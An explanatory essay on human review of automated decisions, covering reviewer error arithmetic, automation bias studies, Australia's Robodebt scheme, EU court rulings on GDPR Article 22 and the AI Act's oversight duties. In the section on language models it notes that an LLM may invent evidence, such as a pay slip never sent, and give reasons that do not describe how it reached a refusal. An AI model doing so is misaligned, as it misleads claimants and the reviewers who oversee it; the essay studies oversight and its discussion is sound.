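# Human review of machine decisions, and what language models change in accountability and collective action

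## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Automated decision-making means delegating to software the decisions that officials, doctors, employers or other people would otherwise make themselves. Public agencies use it to calculate benefits and debts, courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and companies use it to sort job applicants. Most such systems leave part of the decision to a person, and the size of that part affects who can catch a mistake before it does harm and who has to explain the decision afterwards.

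A hypothetical benefit claim shows how a person can be in, on or out of the loop. A woman whose employer has cut her hours asks her city for help with the rent. She sends her lease, three pay slips and a letter explaining that the latest slip includes a one-off holiday payment. The city's software recommends refusing her claim because that slip puts her income just over the limit.

With a human in the loop, the recommendation has no effect until a caseworker approves it. He opens the file, reads the letter, leaves out the holiday payment and grants the claim. His decision is an override, meaning that it departs from the machine's recommendation. With a human on the loop, the software issues the refusal while the caseworker watches a list of the day's decisions, any of which he can stop or reverse. He can still grant the claim, but only if he notices it among several hundred others. With the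 human out of the loop, the refusal takes effect before any person has seen the file. The claimant may appeal, and an official may then read her letter for the first time. By then she has already gone without the money, and no one reads the letters of claimants who do not appeal.

A caseworker who has forty seconds per file and cannot open the pay slips is only formally in the loop. This is nominal review, in which the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on responsibility in medicine, adds that a supervising clinician also needs knowledge and independence. The campaign group Human Rights Watch applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), and counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. Courts face the same problem when a statute covers only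 fully automated decisions.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the language of "the loop" to aviation, weapons control and machine learning, each of which gives the person a different job. In aviation the person prevents harm, and so must be ready to step in when the automation fails (Barshi, 2024, *In, On, and Out of the Loop*). In weapons control the person authorises the use of force. In machine learning the person labels data or gives feedback that developers use to train a model, and may have no power over any single decision. The phrase "a human in the loop" can therefore refer to quite different amounts of control.

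### Rules, scores and language models

The software in the rent case could be any of three kinds. A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written, such as an income limit. A risk-scoring system uses past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, and gives that estimate as a number called a risk score. A large language model (LLM) has learned from large amounts of text and responds to instructions in ordinary language.

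| System | What it needs | What it returns | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | Facts in the fields that the rules mention | A yes, a no or an amount | Writing the rules, entering the facts, handling cases that the rules did not foresee |
| Risk score | Past cases with known outcomes, and the same features for the new case | A number, such as a 70% chance that a claim contains an error | Choosing the cut-off and what happens to claims above it |
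| LLM | Documents and an instruction | Text, such as a summary, a recommendation or a finished letter | Wording the instruction and checking the text against the file |

The holiday payment would cause trouble at a different point in each system. A rule-based system counts the payment as income unless somebody wrote an exception, and it has no field for the letter, but an auditor can find the exact condition that produced the refusal. A risk score is based on past claimants with incomes and rents similar to the woman's, and her letter affects it only if the designers included a feature for that kind of information. An LLM can process the letter as she wrote it, but it may misread it or produce a polished refusal that cites a fourth pay slip she never sent.

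Open-ended text is harder to check than a risk score. The reviewer of a score has a single output to judge, whereas text, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, often has no single correct answer to compare it with. The text can also include reasoning-like output, meaning text that gives reasons for a conclusion, whether or not those reasons produced it. If the LLM writes that the claim fails "because income exceeds the limit in the most recent month", the caseworker can test that sentence against the pay slips, but he cannot assume that it describes how the model arrived at the refusal.

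An agent is an LLM set up to take a series of actions with software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers. In the city's case, it might query the payroll register, change the claimant's record, send the refusal and open proceedings to recover earlier payments. Its supervisor has to follow a plan as well as judge a result, and the steps may come faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep clicking to let an agent continue gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that all the older jobs now fall on this one user, who is supposed to prevent harm and authorise actions, and whose clicks may also be used as training data.

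### Answering for a decision, and acting together

Being present when a decision is made is different from having to answer for it. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist.

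Bovens thought accountability required the possibility of consequences, since without it an official is only providing information. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a wrong put right. Bovens also did not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability. If the city published the code of its rent software, outsiders could read the rules, but no particular body would have to examine them and no official would have to defend them.

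On this definition, taking the caseworker out of the loop does not by itself end accountability, because the city remains an actor that a court can question. The court would ask why the city let this software refuse people in the woman's position, rather than why an official refused her. Nominal review is more awkward, because a tribunal can summon the caseworker who approved the refusal, but he may have nothing to tell it beyond what the screen recommended. The software cannot replace him as the actor, since it can print a justification but has no duty to give one and faces no consequences. Some writers argue that delegation to machines can also create a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

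A single claimant may also struggle to hold the city to account. Suppose the city has wrongly refused four hundred people under the same income rule. Each receives a letter about her own figures that does not mention the others. To get the rule changed, they would probably need collective action, which means several people acting together for a result that none of them can bring about alone.

Collective agency is more demanding, because a group must be able to form its own positions and act on them consistently. A choir has collective agency if it votes on its spring programme and all its members then rehearse it for three months, including those who voted for something else. The vote is its aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's views into one group result. The neighbours don't need one, because they can all see the tree and the job ends when it is gone. The four hundred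 claimants would soon need one to settle what they are asking for, whether to accept a partial repayment, and who may speak for them. Software can help with that work or take it over, so machines may affect a group's agency as well as the decisions it wants to contest.

### When review reduces errors

It is natural to assume that a second look can only help. For yes/no decisions this holds under one condition, which simple arithmetic can state. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils by overriding them. After review, two groups of errors remain: machine errors that the reviewer let through, e(1 − c), and errors that the reviewer introduced, (1 − e)f. Therefore:

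final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If a machine decides 1,000 rent claims with e = 5%, c = 40% and f = 4%, it gets 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of these and leaves 30. He also overrides 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 errors. The total is 68, so review has raised the error rate from 5% to 6.8%.

Review helps when the final error rate is below e:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f < e

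Subtracting e(1 − c) from both sides leaves:

ec > (1 − e)f

To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer must correct more decisions than he spoils, so more than half of his overrides must be right. Correct decisions usually far outnumber errors, so even a small f, the share of correct decisions he spoils, adds many errors. If the machine is accurate and he corrects 40% of its errors, solving for f shows that he can spoil only a small share of its correct decisions before his review makes the results worse.

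| Machine error rate (e) | f must stay below (if c = 40%) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether asking prices for used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from the LLM GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the overall advice overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected 32.2% of the correct advice. Their final accuracy was 61.8%, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always following the advice. The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not professional appraisers. Every group received advice, so the experiment does not show whether people did better with it than they would have done alone.

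*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Reducing one can increase the other. When Mishra and colleagues added separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation, participants rejected less of the correct advice (22.6%) but also less of the wrong advice (35.4%). Accuracy rose to 66.9%, mostly because people agreed more often with a machine that was usually correct. Telling people to be more sceptical would presumably raise both rejection rates. Reviewers need some way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, such as a document that the machine did not use.

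Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, keeps c low. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in airline pilots and distinguished two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker approves the refusal with the letter in front of him. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, which is a particular danger for someone on the loop. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found the bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

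A machine's wrong suggestions can strongly sway the person reviewing them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The product did not exist, and the researchers had planted wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 images, so the figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic. The review calls it plausible that the fluent language of generative models strengthens this bias, though it found no study that had tested this directly.

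The value of c may also depend on e. Mitchell and colleagues revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, which she called the "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to step in. If that holds for caseworkers, a more accurate machine makes review less useful both by leaving fewer errors to correct and by making the reviewer worse at finding them.

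An agency cannot tell from the override rate alone whether its reviewers help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a machine that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7% of cases. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. The caseworker with the 1,000 rent claims made 58 overrides. The final error rate would have been 0.8% if those overrides had corrected all 50 machine errors, and 10.8% if they had all changed correct decisions.

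Planners sometimes assume a value for c. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food-benefit programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that software flags, and reruns the calculation at 60% and 100%. A direct way to measure c is to plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the reviewer catches, a check that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who oversee agents. To estimate f, an agency could have a second official re-examine a sample of the overrides, then compare the number of spoiled decisions with the number that the machine had got right.

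The formula treats every error as equal, which a city may not want to do. A wrongly refused claimant can lose her home, while a wrong payment costs the budget a few hundred euros, so a reviewer who raises the total number of errors might still be worth having if he mainly prevents wrongful refusals. The formula also works only when there are two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong one always gives the right one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, use the same accounting for language models that revise answers to mathematics problems, and have to add another outcome, in which one wrong answer replaces another. A caseworker rewriting an LLM's refusal letter can also replace one error with another, by removing the invented pay slip but getting the income limit wrong.

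## Robodebt: a rule-based system that replaced human checks

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian government's scheme, used between 2015 and 2019, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. It relied on a short rule for estimating their income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that this method did not produce accurate results or comply with social security law. From 2016, software applied the rule and could raise a debt before any official had looked at the case.

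### From checking files to sending letters

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had for years compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. According to Holmes's overview of the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials used to select about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to give more exact pay details, and the department might raise a debt only after that.

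The new scheme entered the federal budget in May 2015 as the main part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them, so the savings depended on handling most cases without an officer.

Under the new process, the department sent the recipient an income figure from the tax office and told her to go online to explain any discrepancy. If she did not reply, or could not support a different figure, the software used the tax office's figure to calculate a debt. The same could happen if she correctly confirmed the figure as her income for the year. The department could also add a 10% penalty. This process shifted the burden of proof on overpayment from the department to the recipient.

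That was often hard to do. The letters asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Some letters never reached former recipients who had moved house. According to Holmes, the staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people online. The 2015 pilots had already shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact. By 27 January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it.

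### The averaging error

The tax office had annual income figures, but the law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. DHS used income averaging, dividing the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had reported.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights. Her contract then ends, and she spends the other 13 fortnights of the financial year on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer gives the tax office the total and enters the whole financial year as her period of employment. The software calculates:

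A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit claimed | No | Yes |

Her annual total is right, but the system infers A$13,000 of undeclared income during the months when she had none. Under a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, a fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce the payment by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850, and the 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

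Averaging also understates her income for the months she worked, but that does not help her, because she claimed no benefit in those months and there is nothing to credit.

Averaging gave the right result for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked for the warehouse worker if her employer had reported the right dates, since A$26,000 divided by 13 fortnights gives her real wage and leaves the benefit months at zero. But employers were allowed to give the whole financial year instead. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission noted in an article on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the Australian tax year do not coincide.

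Some of the people who received these demands had been overpaid, but the averaged figure alone could not show which ones or by how much.

### How the scheme ended

In September 2016 DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. By that Christmas the press was full of reports about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. One report was about a young man's suicide. In *Fearful and forceless*, an opinion article critical of the government, Jones puts the total at A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

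Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. Several tribunal members held that averaging by itself could not prove a debt. DHS followed the tribunal's directions in each of those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, and it did not refer the rulings for a possible appeal, as it should have. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so recipients with the same complaint had little chance of learning that someone else had already won.

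Two Federal Court cases forced a change in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers warned DHS that it had no statutory basis for treating averaged income as proof. The department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who said in September that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became formal, the responsible minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts solely from averaged data.

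Recipients began a class action on the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for unjust enrichment, and the government announced refunds. Holmes reports that the government repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. These amounts may overlap, since the second is close to Jones's figure for all the debts ever raised. The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The New Daily (2023) valued the settlement at A$1.2 billion, which probably includes some of the same refunds and cancelled debts. A further settlement followed in 2025.

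### Who knew

The first legal warning came before the scheme existed. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 included the department's view that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes.

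By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The expected savings had barely changed. Holmes found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed in those few days.

Holmes concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed DHS, knew the proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent, The Northern Daily Leader reported. Campbell had described the missing reference to averaging as an oversight. In a finding quoted by the news site Region, Holmes said Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question of why the need for legislation had disappeared.

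The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, might have stopped the scheme in 2017. DSS sent him a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, but left out the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials sent it but falsely said that DHS had since changed its process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In his April report, the Ombudsman accepted that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department neither had the opinion finalised nor acted on it.

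### What happened to the officials

Holmes named six people in a sealed chapter and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission declined to investigate in June 2024, partly because it had no power to impose sanctions and thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The Canberra Times, *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). It then opened an investigation in April 2025.

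The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had misled DSS officers in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Information Age reported that the investigation cleared the other four: Morrison, Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino.

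The two inquiries disagree about what people believed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was sure that Withnell always knew averaging would be central to the scheme, but thought it possible that colleagues had persuaded him by 26 February 2015 that it needed no new law. So he may have lied about what the scheme did without believing it was unlawful. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the investigators attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

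Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. Withnell admitted to investigators that he wrote the changes that made the proposal appear not to involve averaging. Wilson admitted that she had probably left the 2014 advice out of the reply to the Ombudsman. The law bars prosecutors from using what the two told investigators against them in a criminal trial, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the remaining evidence left reasonable doubt. In Bovens's terms, the forum obtained an explanation, but under rules that prevented the most serious consequence, criminal punishment.

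In separate disciplinary proceedings, the Public Service Commissioner had found by June 2024 that seven current or former public servants had breached their obligations, and seven more cases were still open. Agency heads could fine, reprimand or demote those still in their jobs. By March 2026 the government said that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission had finished. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told Canberra Daily that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The welfare agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017, even though she had agreed to a payment plan.

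Robodebt is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because an auditor could have understood the rule in minutes and the departments had documents showing who had proposed it, who had questioned it and who had signed it. Even so, the court's declaration came almost five years after the first legal warning, and the corruption findings came more than eleven years after it. Officials withheld advice from the people who were supposed to question them, and debt notices didn't explain the calculation to recipients. Both corruption findings concern misleading other officials, so an official who had openly proposed unlawful averaging would not have been corrupt on the same grounds.

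### Would case officers have prevented it?

A manual version of the scheme ran in 2015, before the online system opened. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the software from that of the policy.

| Version | Who handled the case | What happened if the recipient did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | A compliance officer | The officer could require pay details from the employer |
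| Manual version, 2015 | DHS staff | DHS relied on the tax office's data to raise a debt |
| Online version, from 2016 | Software, in most cases | The software averaged the data and raised a debt |

The officer in the earlier reviews could protect the warehouse worker because he had the time and the legal power to find out when she had worked. In the 2015 version, people still handled the cases, but they could raise a debt simply because a recipient had not responded. An officer told to average her income would have sent her the same false demand as the software, and his review would have been nominal. The debts could therefore have been wrong even if officers had stayed in the process.

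Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the corruption report supports his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice. Holmes agreed that officers had used it before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances, and often when the recipient had confirmed that the average matched their real income. Robodebt made averaging the default for people who had not confirmed this.

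Automation mainly increased the number of people harmed. Officers working at the old pace would have reached a small fraction of them before the courts intervened. The government could have hired more staff, but their wages would have reduced the savings that made the scheme attractive. An officer who telephones recipients also hears the same story repeatedly and might start to doubt the rule. Those doubts might not have changed anything, since DHS disregarded tribunal members who had identified the error in writing. The failure seems to have resulted mostly from the unlawful rule, with the software accounting for most of its scale. Their effects can't be separated more exactly because DHS never properly evaluated the manual version before it launched the online one.

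The remedies in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) fit this reading. They call for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, a clear way to seek review, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. They do not require an officer to approve every automated decision. The Royal Commission also wanted the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, and the tribunal's successor to publish important first-level rulings on social security. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, three ministers in the current government, said the government had accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. On the day the corruption findings appeared, Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted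 families*, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

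## The SCHUFA ruling and the legal test of human involvement

In the European Union, a debt raised by software alone, as in Robodebt, would need a specific legal ground. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

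Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply when a person approves each decision. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. They can also divide the work, so that one company's software produces a score and another company formally decides.

### The credit score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate how likely that person is to repay a loan. A woman known in the court papers as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added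 that its clients made the actual decisions.

On that view, OQ had nobody to ask, because SCHUFA had the information but hadn't made the decision, and the lender that made it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The state of Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

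In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is already a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, fully automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. For the effect on the applicant, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

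The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an agency could settle people's loan applications without meeting the conditions of Article 22 or having to explain its scores. They saw this as a way around the law. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody affected complains.

Under the ruling, SCHUFA could continue credit scoring if one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court thought the only exception that could apply was a section of Germany's data protection law, and seriously doubted that this section was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to check whether it was.

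The judges did not say how much a bank employee must do for her involvement to count. They avoided the question by treating the score, which is calculated before she sees the file, as the decision. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that this argument rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another reads such applicants' pay slips and lends to 40 of every 100. The score is probably a decision when it goes to the first bank, but may not be when it goes to the second. Yet the agency calculated it the same way for both, and might not know how either uses it.

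The same reasoning might cover the city's rent software if caseworkers almost always accept its recommendations. That is less certain, because the court was dealing with a gap in the borrower's protection that arose when the lender made the decision but the agency held the information behind the score. A city that runs its own software cannot claim that somebody else has the information.

### What an explanation must contain

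In 2025 the court ruled on what people can demand to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", yet it also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The agency supplied nothing more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision accepted that the agency had done its duty.

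The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She needed the explanation to contest the decision, so it had to be concise and intelligible. An agency cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It has to make clear which of the person's data it used. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, she might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

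An agency can no longer refuse an explanation just by citing trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally excluded access in such cases.

In Robodebt, one line in the letter would have been enough of an explanation: "We divided your yearly income equally between 26 fortnights." The warehouse worker would have seen what was wrong. An LLM's reasoning-like output could be just as clear and still fall short, because the court asked for the procedure actually applied, and the output may not describe it. The ruling also concerns automated decisions under Article 22, so an organisation that convinces a court that its reviewer had a real part in the decision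 may escape both this duty to explain and the prohibition.

### Proposals to weaken Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would have allowed organisations to automate decisions when the article's conditions are met, even if a person could have made the decision instead. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the plan as a move away from the general ban.

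National governments seem to have resisted the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of that position, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists changes to the GDPR's rules on data requests, breach reports and scientific research, among others, but none to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The Commission's wording could still return, but for now the court's interpretation of Article 22 stands.

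### How much human involvement is enough

Before *SCHUFA*, European data protection authorities had tried to stop nominal review from counting as human involvement. Their 2018 guidance requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that under this guidance and similar British advice, a reviewer agreeing with the machine too often is a sign that the decision is really automated.

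That test is crude, because a careful reviewer will also accept nearly all of an accurate machine's recommendations, and a caseworker who wants to look independent could override a few at random. By the earlier arithmetic, most of those overrides would turn correct decisions into errors.

The UK put a version of the test into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision there counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify what does or does not qualify. It also relaxed the rules for solely automated decisions. Unless a significant decision uses sensitive data such as health records, an organisation may generally automate it if the person affected is informed and can comment, obtain human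 intervention and contest the outcome.

Some American state rules are more detailed than others. Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law requires "meaningful human review" when public agencies use the technology for high-impact decisions. In 2025, California's privacy agency finalised more detailed rules for businesses that automate significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, with compliance required from January 2027. A decision falls outside those rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, examines it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The caseworker who cannot open the pay slips would fail this test because she cannot examine that other information.

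Article 14 of the EU's AI Act approaches oversight from the design of the system. It covers high-risk systems, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers must build them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
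- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU adopted an amendment on 29 June that delayed them, as the Society for Computers & Law reported in *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

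### Green's objection

Green does not think better wording will solve the problem. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, ranging from laws to manuals for risk scores. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes, and Green concluded from the research available in 2021 that people cannot do this reliably. He also thinks the job is badly conceived, since an agency that adopts software for predicting better than its staff then asks the same staff to recognise when the software is wrong.

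Green argues that if reviewers cannot do what the law expects, requiring human review makes things worse, because it makes a doubtful system look safe enough to use. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those changes raise the same concerns about error and due process that led the court to insist on discretion.

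Human oversight also provides someone to blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief said the technology had not failed and blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. He had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the officers, who had no say in whether the city used it.

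Green would replace the requirement for human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable, and show evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. If officials trust a system so little that they want staff to override it often, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

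Robodebt supports part of this argument, because a public justification would have exposed the averaging rule before anyone received a letter. A written justification is only useful if it is honest, and the proposal that went to Cabinet was not. Green's approach would have worked better because outsiders, including lawyers who knew what the law required, could have read the document.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

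In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues accept much of this criticism but consider the evidence mixed, since operators have caught machine errors in some studies. They think it is too early to dismiss oversight when nobody has defined what would make it effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and propose four conditions for its effectiveness.

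The person needs causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work gives her none. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose the right response, though she need not understand everything about the system. She needs self-control, so that she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job too dull for anyone to keep paying attention. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent the harm.

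In the rent case, a caseworker could have the authority to grant the claim, the letter in front of him and a clear head, and still approve the refusal because his manager rewards him for closing files quickly. Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can have a similar effect. A reviewer who must explain every override but no approvals may approve recommendations he thinks are wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on their conditions and suggests that more motivating work could encourage better intentions, though this would not stop someone who means to do harm.

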